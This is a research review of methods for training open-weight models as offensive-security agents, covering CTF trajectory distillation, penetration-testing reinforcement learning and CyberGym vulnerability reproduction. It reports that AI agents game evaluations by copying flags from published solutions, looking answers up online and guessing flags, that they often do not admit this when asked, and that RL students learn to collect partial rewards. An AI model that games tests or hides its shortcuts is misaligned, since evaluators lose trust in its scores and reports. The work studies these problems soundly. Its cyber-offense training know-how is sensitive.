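The CTF-Abacus software finds the step in each run where the flag first appears. A language model judge then looks for an earlier step that actually attacked the target. If it finds one, the run counts as backed by execution. When the flag first appears in the agent's reasoning, a person decides whether the agent worked it out or got it some other way.

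| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target and then saw the flag | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked the flag out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Saw the flag without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, got it from a leak, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. That share ranged from 8.6% on one test set to 31.0% on Cybench. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it.

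These figures depend on judgement. Security researchers who re-examined 92 runs without seeing the original verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack was demonstrated. Milner and colleagues also acknowledge that a real solution to a very simple puzzle can look like a shortcut. If a beginners' puzzle hides its flag in plain text, reading the text may be the intended solution, so some of the 151 cases counted as exposed flags may be fair solutions.

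Other audits have found very different rates. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that successful cheating was relatively rare in its tests. On Cybench, it found that agents had obtained only four solutions by searching online, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. Agents often tried to guess flags but never succeeded.

At the other extreme, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Of 210 successful runs, 78 (37.1%) showed at least one sign of cheating, whether or not the agent needed to cheat to succeed. Nobody had told the models that searching for solutions was forbidden.

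*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found a similar effect on NYU CTF Bench. Adding web search to an agent raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the records showed it copying flags from public pages. In a separate comparison, agents solved 14.4% of the NYU puzzles but only 6.3% of new puzzles in live competitions. The live puzzles may have been harder, but they also had no published solutions for the agents to find or remember.

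### Shortcuts as training examples

A shortcut that inflates a test score can do more harm in a training set, where it can teach the student to take shortcuts. Supervised fine-tuning makes the student more likely to repeat the teacher's commands from every run that passes the filter, including commands that look for a carelessly exposed flag. The student may then score higher on tests with similar flaws without getting better at attacking real systems, which have no flag to find.

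Milner and colleagues raise this concern about CTF-Dojo, pointing out that its filter accepts a run based on the flag without examining how the agent got it. The CTF-Dojo team read some of the runs, but they were looking for leftover hints.

If the 16.2% rate applied to CTF-Dojo, about 79 of its 486 training runs would be unsupported. The true number may well be lower, because CTF-Dojo's teachers date from 2025 and CAISI found no successful online lookups on Cybench by the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested from that period. Newer open-weight teachers could be riskier. In tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-0528 never tried to cheat, but the newer DeepSeek-V4 Pro tried to cheat on five of the 23 tasks when it wasn't told not to.

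It is also unclear how much harm a few dozen such runs would do. Most steps in a shortcut run may still be ordinary investigation, and in the software experiments described earlier, students learned a great deal even from failed runs. Measuring the harm would require training students with and without the shortcut runs, which Milner and colleagues did not do.

Shortcuts are hard to filter out. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for suspicious words in the command that first revealed the flag. It flagged 29.0% of the unsupported runs and 28.2% of the runs with a real attack, so it barely separated the two. The same command can be normal analysis in one puzzle and expose the answer in another.

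Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

Milner and colleagues propose judging each run by its whole sequence of actions and outputs. A run would earn full credit only if the record showed an attack on the target before the flag appeared. Researchers would report both the usual scores and how agents obtained their flags. Milner and colleagues also suggest keeping better records of which tools an agent used and what it retrieved.

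They also propose comparing several models' runs on the same puzzle, which can reveal puzzles that expose their flags. Removing those puzzles would help, but a training set would also need a check on each run. Of the 196 puzzles that at least one model solved, 40.3% had a mixture of execution-backed runs and others, and only five exposed the flag to all six models.

A simpler measure is to tell the teacher not to cheat. When Kouremetis and colleagues added a plain instruction to solve the task legitimately, the share of successful runs that used shortcuts fell from 37.1% to 14.7%. A stricter instruction, with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure, lowered it to 5.9%. The number of clean solutions rose from 132 to 174 with either instruction, which suggests that many models had taken shortcuts on puzzles they could solve properly. Adding such an instruction when collecting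 training runs could therefore replace some unusable successes with good examples. Some models still took shortcuts, so Kouremetis and colleagues also recommend blocking internet access, isolating the machines and using unpublished puzzles.

### Choosing between simulation and execution

Simulation's main advantage is that it can cover more puzzles. Cyber-Zero needed only a writeup for each puzzle and drew on 4,610 puzzles, while CTF-Dojo needed working files and got runs from 274. Simulation can also expand a small set of runs. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* expanded about 5,000 customer-service runs into 90,000 simulated ones. Qwen3-8B averaged 35.7% on a customer-service test after training on the original runs and 49.3% after training on the simulated ones. The same approach might work with CTF-Dojo's runs.

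The resources each approach needs are harder to compare. Containers are now easy to build, but few executed runs succeed. CTF-Dojo's teacher models made about 7,900 attempts and succeeded in roughly one in eight. About half of Cyber-Zero's 18,564 runs passed its filters, helped by a simulated terminal that gave hints. But each simulated run needs a second model to write the outputs, and Cyber-Zero trained on many more runs than CTF-Dojo did.

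Execution is more reliable than simulation, possibly by more than simulated outputs suggest. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the full state of a simulated system and the code of a tool, then asked them to predict the result of using it. DeepSeek-V3.2 always predicted the correct state when nothing changed, but did so only 22% of the time when one or two things changed and 8.5% when three to six did. Its visible replies were still correct in more than three quarters of these cases. A simulated terminal can therefore show the right output even when the model has the machine's state wrong.

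The test required exact matches and did not involve hacking, so it may exaggerate the problem for Cyber-Zero. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* argues that consistent replies are enough for learning to use tools, and that a simulated weather service need not report the real weather. This is reasonable when the agent only has to read an answer, but less reassuring when an attack takes several steps and each step depends on changes the previous one made.

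No published trial isolates the effect of execution. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero used the same student models, training settings and scaffold, but differed in their puzzles, number of runs, use of hints and choice of teachers. The teachers probably matter least, since CTF-Dojo's 32B student reached 31.3% when trained on DeepSeek's runs alone. To avoid overlap with the tests, Cyber-Zero excluded every competition that had supplied test puzzles, while CTF-Dojo removed three individual puzzles. CTF-Dojo kept other puzzles from some of the same competitions, which may have given its students a small advantage.

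CTF-Dojo already has the materials for a fair comparison of real and simulated execution, with both a working container and a writeup for each of 150 puzzles. The same teacher model could attempt each puzzle twice with the same hints, once in the container and once against a simulated terminal. Researchers could then train matching student models on equal numbers of runs from each.

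## Does the approach work for penetration testing, and does reinforcement learning add to it?

Unlike a CTF puzzle, a penetration test usually has neither a target known to have a flaw nor a flag that proves success. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) ran agents on Game of Active Directory, a practice network that resembles a small company's badly maintained Windows systems. Its five servers belong to three domains, each a group of machines and accounts administered together. The agent starts with control of a single Linux machine on the network and has to discover the other machines, collect passwords and work its way to control of the domains.

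The agent has only the information its commands have revealed, and its mistakes can do lasting damage. A failed exploit may crash the server, and too many password guesses may lock an account the agent needs later.

The steps also depend on one another, so failures accumulate. An agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each of six phases would complete all six only about 26% of the time. On a benchmark cited by He and colleagues, agents averaged 0.41 out of 1 on the separate stages of an attack, while fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a task that required combining several vulnerabilities, and only about 17% of attempts completed the chain.

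Frontier models can now take over some small networks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each captured all three domains in three of five runs by Happe and Cito. Training experiments with open-weight student models have used simpler targets. The two main ones used AutoPenBench, where each task has a single vulnerable machine and a flag.

### Learning from human walkthroughs

The first of these, *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, August 2025), used human experts in place of a teacher model. It started from more than 500 walkthroughs of practice machines, collected from sites such as Hack The Box and VulnHub. A program extracted the commands and their outputs. The walkthroughs lacked the experts' reasoning, so a helper model wrote a plausible thought for each command, and people proofread the results. This gave about 14,000 steps, each with a thought, a command and an output.

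The student was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, built on Qwen3. Given the history of a walkthrough up to some point, it generated several versions of the next thought and command. A program scored each version on its format and on how closely its command matched the expert's. Training then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which made the versions that scored above the group's average more likely. This stage is "offline" reinforcement learning because it used fixed records instead of live attempts.

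In the offline stage, the program compares text without running the command, so it gives little reward to a different command that would have worked just as well.

In the second stage, the student attempted InterCode-CTF puzzles in a live environment. It earned a large reward for finding a flag and a small one for each command that ran successfully, and lost points for commands that failed. Kong and colleagues then tested several versions of the student, giving each three attempts per task. The table shows how many tasks each version solved.

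| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| Live practice only | 3 | 4 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, then live practice | 8 | 6 |

The full method scored 24.2% on AutoPenBench and 15.0% on Cybench. On AutoPenBench, each stage alone added two solved tasks and the combination added seven, which suggests that the walkthroughs made the live practice more productive. On Cybench, the combined gain was the sum of the separate gains. The numbers are small, so a few lucky runs could change either pattern.

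Surprisingly, supervised fine-tuning gained nothing, although it produced all the gains in Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo. Fine-tuning may have failed because it made the student reproduce the helper model's invented thoughts word for word. Offline reinforcement learning scored only the command and the format, so the student could keep its own way of reasoning. Another possible reason is that walkthroughs tend to leave out dead ends. Cyber-Zero found that training on runs with few errors made a student worse.

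*Pen-Strategist* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning barely improved a model's attack strategies, while GRPO improved them substantially. However, the experiment graded written plans, and even a good plan can fail when an agent tries to carry it out.

Kong and colleagues are too generous in describing their Cybench score as the best for an open model and level with the best closed models they compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their comparison does not include, and the largest Cyber-Zero student each solved seven Cybench tasks with one attempt per task, though in different scaffolds.

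The AutoPenBench result is more impressive. The small student went from solving one task to solving eight, while GPT-4o solved seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine. The student's live practice included only beginner CTF puzzles, so some of what it learned there seems to have carried over to finding and attacking a machine on a network.

### Where the 72.72% comes from

*xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher AutoPenBench score. Its fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved 24 of the 33 tasks (72.72%), while the model without fine-tuning solved ten. The survey by He and colleagues also lists the 72.72% score.

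Phung and colleagues drew their training data largely from writeups of more than 1,000 practice machines. They turned the writeups into questions and answers with machine-written reasoning, and added a public collection of security instructions and responses. The data was not made up of trajectories, so the student model learned to answer questions about attacks without following a run turn by turn.

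The agent relies heavily on its scaffold, which divides an attack into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, keeps a graph of the remaining tasks, and revises the plan when a step fails. The scaffold can also look up techniques in a library. It gives the agent "grey-box prompts", which Phung and colleagues describe in one place as partial information about the target, such as hints about its protocols, and in another as summaries of the agent's earlier work. The inconsistency matters because hints about the target would make the test easier, rather than only helping the agent remember what it had done.

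The paper doesn't plainly state whether the untrained model ran in this same scaffold. It says all systems had the same tools and limits, but in its tables, the label "Base" beside Llama 3.1 405B seems to mean the model ran without VulnBot, the scaffold from which xOffense developed. Llama completed 49% of the intermediate steps without VulnBot, 69% with it and 40% in another scaffold, PentestGPT, so changing the scaffold can change the same model's score by almost 30 percentage points.

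In Kong and colleagues' simpler setup, the untrained Qwen3-32B solved only three or four AutoPenBench tasks in three attempts, compared with ten in the xOffense paper, which used five runs. The scaffold and the extra attempts may explain that difference. Training can then account for at most the other 14 tasks that the trained model solved, and for fewer if the untrained model lacked part of the scaffold.

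Training probably accounts for a good part of the gain. In a separate experiment, Phung and colleagues ran the trained and untrained models on six practice machines, with and without the library. Without the library, the trained model did better on all six. With it, the trained model completed every step on a machine called WestWild, while the untrained model completed a quarter of them. However, these machines come from VulnHub, which also supplied some of the training writeups. Phung and colleagues say they prevented overlap with the tests but do not explain how they checked.

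The library's contribution is also hard to predict. When Peng and colleagues removed the libraries from six other scaffolds, three scored higher, mostly because library searches had been returning material that did not fit the target. In the same study, two general coding agents with simple instructions beat most of the specialised scaffolds. An elaborate scaffold can evidently limit a model's performance, so some parts of xOffense may not have helped.

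### Practice without a teacher

Human walkthroughs are limited in number. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) avoided both walkthroughs and teachers by generating puzzles automatically. Their Random-Crypto program chooses one of 50 kinds of cryptography puzzle, picks random keys and a random flag, and has a language model add a short story. The team generated 5,000 puzzles for training and checked another 50 by hand for testing.

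The student, Llama 3.1 8B, could run Python code up to four times per attempt. The largest reward was for finding the flag, with smaller ones for running code without errors and using the right format. The team trained it only on easy puzzles because, in early trials with harder ones, it found the flag so rarely that it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead.

The student learned the format first. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 40% to 80% within about 50 training steps, while the share of attempts that found the flag rose slowly from 10% to 30% over all of training.

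The student trained without hints solved 88% of the easy test puzzles at least once in eight attempts. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper's introduction gives the untrained score as 35%, but the improvements in one of its tables imply 10%. The 10% figure matches the untrained model's score on puzzles of all difficulties, so 35% may be the fairer baseline. The trained student was also unreliable, solving only 24% of the puzzles in a majority of its attempts.

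The gain did not generalise far. On 120 picoCTF puzzles from several categories, the same student solved 8% within eight attempts, about one percentage point more than before training. Two other versions, which received hints during some or all of their training, solved 18%. The agent could not work efficiently with the files that came with 95 of the puzzles, which limited every version's score.

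Muzsai and colleagues also tested the student models on 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. One version's score rose from 4% to 19%, and the others barely changed. Random guessing among eight options would produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Scores so far below that level suggest that the students often failed to give a usable answer, so the improvement may have little to do with cryptography.

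### Why rare success is expensive

The trouble with the harder puzzles follows from how GRPO works. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. In its simplest form, the method gives that attempt the value

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, because all failed or all succeeded, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

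If only success is rewarded and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. The student learns only from these mixed groups. With eight attempts per group, a student that succeeds 1% of the time learns from about 8% of its groups, while one that succeeds 30% of the time learns from about 94%. Raising the success rate before reinforcement learning begins can therefore give the student more than ten times as many groups to learn from for the same number of attempts.

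Practice is also slow in penetration testing. An attempt may take dozens of commands, and the target must be reset before the next one. He and colleagues identify rare success and resource-intensive resets as the main remaining limits on this kind of training. One copy of the network in *Cochise* needs at least 32 GB of memory and about 190 GB of disk space, and a researcher would want to run many at once. OpenAI, which applied reinforcement learning on CTF challenges to gpt-oss, can sustain far more failed attempts than a university team.

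Rewarding partial progress lets the student learn even when it never reaches the goal, but it may learn to collect partial rewards instead of reaching the goal. In Pentest-R1's live practice, eight harmless commands that ran without errors could earn most of the reward for a flag. Training the student to copy a teacher before reinforcement learning raises its success rate without changing what the reward measures.

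### Copying first, then practising

The clearest evidence for combining imitation with reinforcement learning comes from one phase of penetration testing, in which an agent with an ordinary account on a Linux machine must gain full control of it. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights for this task. They first trained it to imitate 2,000 successful runs by the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash on automatically generated machines, then used reinforcement learning on machines of the same kind.

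Each version of the model had 120 runs, ten on each of 12 scenarios. The untrained model gained control within 20 rounds in 40.8% of runs. Training it to copy frontier agent trajectories raised this to 79.2%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run, so the first stage closed 65% of the gap between the untrained model and Opus, and the two stages together closed 89%.

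Reinforcement learning mainly taught the student model to finish attacks before it ran out of rounds. After imitation training alone, it often ran out on two scenarios because it tested too few passwords or completed a multi-step attack too slowly. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in all ten runs on both.

The main comparison doesn't show that the student needed a teacher, because it includes no student trained with reinforcement learning alone. That might have worked, since the untrained model already succeeded fairly often. Kong and colleagues tested such a student in the Pentest-R1 experiment. With only live practice, it completed three AutoPenBench tasks, compared with eight for the full method. But the full method's first stage used walkthroughs and offline rewards, so the result supports training before live practice more than it supports copying a teacher in particular.

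Normann and colleagues also compared different kinds of teacher runs and varied how much of the teacher's reasoning the student copied. In some runs, the teacher could see the solution, but the team removed it before training the student on them. The figures are success rates on generated machines the student had not seen, after copying alone, without reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning in the training runs | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher did not |
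|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Shortened | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

Full reasoning was best either way, and the best student learned from a teacher that had to find the solution itself. This supports the concern that CTF-Dojo's hints, which Zhuo and colleagues took from writeups, let the teacher skip the investigation that would justify its next command. But those hints also produced successful runs on puzzles the teachers had failed to solve. Normann and colleagues gave every student the same number of runs, so their comparison doesn't measure the benefit of these extra runs. Hints may still be worth using on puzzles the teacher can't solve without them.

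During reinforcement learning, success on unfamiliar machines eventually fell while success on the training machines stayed high. The largest drop, from 90% to 75%, came when the team added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. The student had learned to try familiar attacks before checking whether the machine had the relevant weakness. The team avoided most of the drop by stopping training early and choosing a different bonus.

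The 93.3% also depends on how similar the tests were to the training. Ten of the 12 scenarios used kinds of weakness that the student was trained on, with different programs, passwords and file locations. The team deliberately left one kind out of the training, which involves Docker, a system for running containers. The student succeeded in only two of ten runs on the Docker scenario. It identified the opportunity each time but usually couldn't complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model without this training, succeeded in all ten, probably because it already had more knowledge of Docker.

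### What each source of training can offer

A teacher's runs are the best format of training data for the student because they contain the kinds of reasoning, real outputs and mistakes that the student will encounter in its own work. They are also easy to collect when the teacher is good at the task. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 99.2% of its test runs, and training on 2,000 of its runs produced most of the student's improvement. But a teacher can't supply successful runs for attacks it never completes.

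Human walkthroughs are useful for penetration testing mainly because they can cover such attacks. But they are written for people, and leave out much of the reasoning and most of the failed attempts. This may be why supervised fine-tuning did not improve results in Pentest-R1, though *xOffense* reports a large gain from training on writeups in question-and-answer form.

The student's own attempts are the only source that covers its mistakes, but they are also the most demanding. Normann and colleagues used roughly 24,000 practice runs to reach the version they chose, about 12 times the number of teacher runs, on a task where success was already common. No published experiment compares all three sources with the same student and test, so how much each one helps is unknown.

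### Training on whole attacks

Little public work trains open-weight models on complete attacks across several machines, but logs that could serve as training data are starting to appear. Happe and Cito have published logs of frontier models attacking their practice network, with every command and output, for use in studying agents' behavior. Training on the logs from closed models could conflict with the providers' terms, and a student model trained on a small set of runs on one network would learn a lot that is specific to that network.

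Generated networks could provide more variety. Dreadnode's *Worlds*, a commercial tool, creates artificial networks and samples possible attack paths through them for training. A conference talk, [un]prompted's *Trajectory-Aware Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Security Agents* (2026), presents an open-source process of supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Neither shows how well a student performed on a whole network.

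The cost of collecting runs should not be a serious obstacle. In Happe and Cito's tests, an hour of Gemini 3 Flash cost about $1.75 and an hour of Claude Opus 4.7 about $21. But an open-weight teacher would first have to succeed on a network often enough to produce runs worth copying.

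## Does it work on vulnerabilities in real software?

The training described so far mostly used puzzles and practice machines designed to be broken into. Vulnerabilities in real software are accidental, and the code around them serves other purposes. In CyberGym, a benchmark of past vulnerabilities in open-source projects, the median program has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median repair changes one file and seven lines. The agent gets a description of about 24 words and has to work out what input would reach the faulty lines and make them fail. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

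Skill at other agent work does not guarantee success on these tasks. Wang and colleagues tested three open-weight models that other teams had trained as software-engineering agents. None solved more than 2.0% of the tasks, despite strong results on software repair. GPT-4.1 scored about the same in two scaffolds designed for CTF puzzles as in two general coding scaffolds. Zhuo and colleagues tested their Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo student models only on puzzles, so it is unclear how those models would do on programs of this size.

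### A crash before the repair and none after it

CyberGym checks whether the agent's input crashes the program, because real software has no flag to find. The benchmark covers memory errors in C and C++ programs, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. These errors often have no visible effect, so Wang and colleagues built each program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and print a report when such an error occurs.

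Let $b^-$ be the program before the repair and $b^+$ the program after it. Let $C(b,x)$ be 1 if input $x$ crashes build $b$, and 0 if it does not. The input passes if

$$V(x) = C(b^-,x)\,\bigl(1 - C(b^+,x)\bigr)$$

equals 1. An input that crashes neither build scores 0, and so does one that crashes both, because it has probably triggered some other flaw. The agent can try inputs on the unrepaired build and read the error reports, but it never sees the repaired build.

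The check shows that the two builds behave differently, but not that the described flaw is the reason. The repaired build may fix several flaws, so an input that triggers any of them can pass. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined 1,286 passing inputs from the open-weight model GLM-5.3. It classed 89 as triggering a different flaw and found too little evidence to judge another 10. Excluding both groups lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. The lower score is an estimate, because a language model made nearly all of the wrong-flaw judgements and nobody has independently checked them.

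Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks. In some, the description and the repair were for a different flaw than the one in the reference crash report. In others, the supposedly repaired program still contained a version of the flaw, so a correct input could crash both builds and fail the check.

A few CyberGym tasks are also very easy. The benchmark's creators recommend a sample of ten tasks, and in two of them the reference input is an empty file. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* found that almost any input solves these two. Small Qwen models without special security training succeeded on them in 68 of 72 runs.

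### How CyberFactory makes its training runs

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, trained an open-weight model on this kind of task. They released the student, OpenAegis, in August 2026.

The team first turned public vulnerability records into tasks that a computer could check with the two-build test. The easiest source was *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2024), a collection assembled from 6,138 vulnerabilities, which supplies both builds and an input that triggers the flaw. Another source was OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding flaws in open-source projects by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs, known as fuzzing. For these flaws, the team searched each project's history for the change that stopped the crash.

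CVE records, the entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, were the hardest source to use. They typically list the affected versions but don't include a working test, so the team had to find the fix and build the program with and without it. The team discarded tasks that existing models could solve by writing an input directly. Where the developers' notes on a fix were too vague to serve as a task description, a language model wrote a better one.

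The team also created security questions and tasks in repairing vulnerabilities, the skill that the CyberForge paper tested, but they report results only for reproducing vulnerabilities.

The teacher, GLM 5.2, then attempted the tasks. On its own, it tended to write inputs by hand and try them without a consistent plan. Yang and colleagues therefore gave it the same written procedure, which they call a skill, for every task. They instructed the teacher to inspect the program and how to build it, explore possible inputs with suitable testing tools, check the resulting evidence, and change approach if the check fails.

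A teacher given a general procedure still has to find the answer itself, unlike one given the writeups in CTF-Dojo. The teacher of Normann and colleagues' best student also found the answers itself.

Finally, the team used the runs that passed the checks for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5-397B. With 397 billion weights, this student is more than ten times as large as any discussed so far, and training it took 256 graphics processors. The aim is for the student to have learned to follow the procedure by habit, so it is not given the procedure during testing.

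### From 29.6% to 58.1%

Yang and colleagues gave each model one hour per task, with the same scaffold and tools. None of the models in this comparison had the written procedure.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (student before training) | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2 (teacher) | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis (student after training) | 397 billion | 58.1% |

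On 1,507 tasks, the student's gain of 28.5 points amounts to about 430 more solved tasks. That is far too many to be luck.

The student also beat its teacher by 14.8 points. As in Cyber-Zero, guidance and filtering had made the training runs better than the teacher's ordinary work. The guidance alone had a modest effect on the teacher's score. With it, GLM 5.2 solved 46.5% of tasks, averaged over five separate 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in a single one-hour attempt. The main benefit was more training data, because the teacher could produce about four times as many successes within the same total time limit.

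The team did not report how the untrained Qwen model performs when it can read the procedure, which would show how much of the gain required training. They also did not train a student on runs that GLM 5.2 produced without the procedure, so the procedure's value for producing training data is uncertain.

The teacher, GLM 5.2, can also score far higher than 43.3%. NSFOCUS, a security company, reports 93.6% on the same 1,507 tasks for a system it built around this model. OpenAegis therefore beat its teacher in one scaffold with a one-hour limit, and a better scaffold can evidently raise the score more than this training did.

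### Following the procedure without being told

Yang and colleagues measured the average number of times per run that each model explored inputs with testing tools and validated the evidence, both of which the procedure recommends.

| Model | Exploration steps | Validation steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| GLM 5.2 with the procedure | 2.06 | 2.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OpenAegis | 1.32 | 1.05 |

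Neither original model worked this way without instructions. OpenAegis did, though less often than the teacher did with instructions, and the training runs are the only plausible source of this behavior. OpenAegis also built programs with memory checks 1,795 times during the test, compared with 155 for the untrained model. It submitted five or more inputs in 2.0% of runs, down from 10.4%.

Some of the student's other habits probably came from the teacher's usual style. For example, the student's average number of operations per terminal command rose from 2.7 to 5.5. The teacher, GLM 5.2, averaged 5.27 without the procedure and slightly fewer with it, so the procedure is unlikely to have caused the increase.

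These counts show that the student learned the procedure, but not that following it produced the extra successes. To show that, the team would have to compare similar tasks on which the student did and did not follow it. Yang and colleagues note that GLM 5.2 can depend too heavily on the procedure, and that some programs still need a handmade input instead of fuzzing.

Fuzzing may also inflate CyberGym scores. An agent that tries many inputs is more likely to trigger a flaw other than the described one, and some of those inputs will pass CyberGym's check. Ding and Wu audited only GLM-5.3, so the size of this effect for OpenAegis is unknown.

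### The contribution of memory management

Long runs can fill the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once. When the context is 90% full, CyberFactory's scaffold has the model replace the history with a structured summary. The summary keeps confirmed findings, failed attempts, open ideas and unfinished work, and drops old logs and search results.

OpenAegis scored 58.1% with these summaries, 52.1% when the scaffold kept the full history, and 45.6% when it cut off older text. Summaries helped most on tasks that needed more than 40 tool uses, where they raised the score from 40.2% to 48.7%. With summaries, 7.0% of runs failed by running out of context, down from 18.7%.

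These six points should not simply be subtracted from the gain from training, because Yang and colleagues say all the models used the same scaffold. But the student had an advantage in using it because, unlike the other models, it had practised continuing from the same kind of summary in its training runs.

Without summaries, OpenAegis scored 52.1%, still 22.5 points above the untrained Qwen model, so most of the improvement does not depend on them. However, its lead over Kimi K2.7 nearly disappeared. The timing of the summaries also affected the score, which was 54.5% when the model wrote them with its context window 80% full and 56.8% at 95%. The headline result uses the best of the three settings, chosen on the test itself, so it may slightly overstate the model's performance.

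### Did the student train on the test?

CyberGym and CyberFactory draw on the same sources. Of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, 1,368 come from ARVO and the other 139 are more recent OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities. Those 1,368 tasks are equivalent to about 22% of ARVO's 6,138 vulnerabilities, so a training set drawn from ARVO without exclusions would very probably contain many of the test tasks.

Yang and colleagues do not say whether they removed CyberGym's tasks from the training data. This is a serious omission, because without that information readers can't tell how much of the 28.5-point gain would carry over to new vulnerabilities.

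Overlap would matter because a successful training trajectory contains the input that passed the check. A student that remembered that input, or just the right approach, could solve the task without working it out. The team could include only tasks that the teacher had solved. The teacher solved fewer than half of CyberGym's tasks in a typical attempt, but repeated attempts would have solved more, so this restriction does not tightly limit how much the student could have remembered.

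The student's behavior does not show whether it solved the tasks afresh or remembered them. It explored and validated more, which might suggest fresh work, but it could also repeat those steps on a task it remembered. The share of runs in which it submitted exactly one input rose from 37.9% to 48.2%, which could reflect either more careful testing or a remembered answer.

Wang and colleagues checked for a related problem, that models might have read about CyberGym's vulnerabilities during general training. They compared each model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training data ended. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on the earlier vulnerabilities and 5.6% on the later ones, while three other models did about as well or slightly better on the later ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. This suggests that exposure to public reports and code did not greatly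 inflate the scores, but training directly on successful runs is a much stronger form of exposure.

The CyberFactory team say they have released their training tasks, so it should be possible to measure the overlap. A researcher could compare those tasks with CyberGym's and score OpenAegis only on the CyberGym tasks that don't appear in the training set. A stricter test would also leave out every project in the training set, because different flaws in one project often involve the same code and file formats. Normann and colleagues' student model did much worse on the one kind of weakness missing from its training, so a lower score on unfamiliar projects would not be surprising.

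Previously unreported vulnerabilities offer the cleanest test, because no model could have memorised them. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system that combines fine-tuned open-weight models with a logic solver. It too was tested on ARVO, and the paper acknowledges that the models' general training data may have included the collection. But the system also found five previously unreported vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues report no test of OpenAegis on unreported vulnerabilities.

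### Finding a bug and exploiting one

CyberGym's main task gives the agent a description of a bug that has already been found. The description usually includes the bug's approximate location, type and cause, which removes much of the search. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, the agents correctly identified the faulty function in almost every run the researchers examined, including runs that failed. The hard part was building an input that reached the function. Success fell sharply as the reference input got larger, probably because a larger input has to satisfy more of the program's format rules.

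The task is much harder without a description of the vulnerability. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9.4% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities with the description and 3.5% without it. The ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities does seem to be related to the ability to find new ones. When Wang and colleagues had agents search 431 current projects for unknown flaws, GPT-5, which was better at reproduction, found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven. Two models are too few to establish how closely the abilities are related. *CyberGym-E2E*, a newer benchmark with 615 real vulnerabilities, tests discovery, proof of concept and repair together.

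Exploiting a vulnerability goes further than reproducing it. A crash shows that a program mishandles memory, but an attacker usually wants to make the program run commands of their choosing. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents an input that already triggered a vulnerability and asked them to turn it into a working attack. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. Many of the ordinary programs come from CyberGym.

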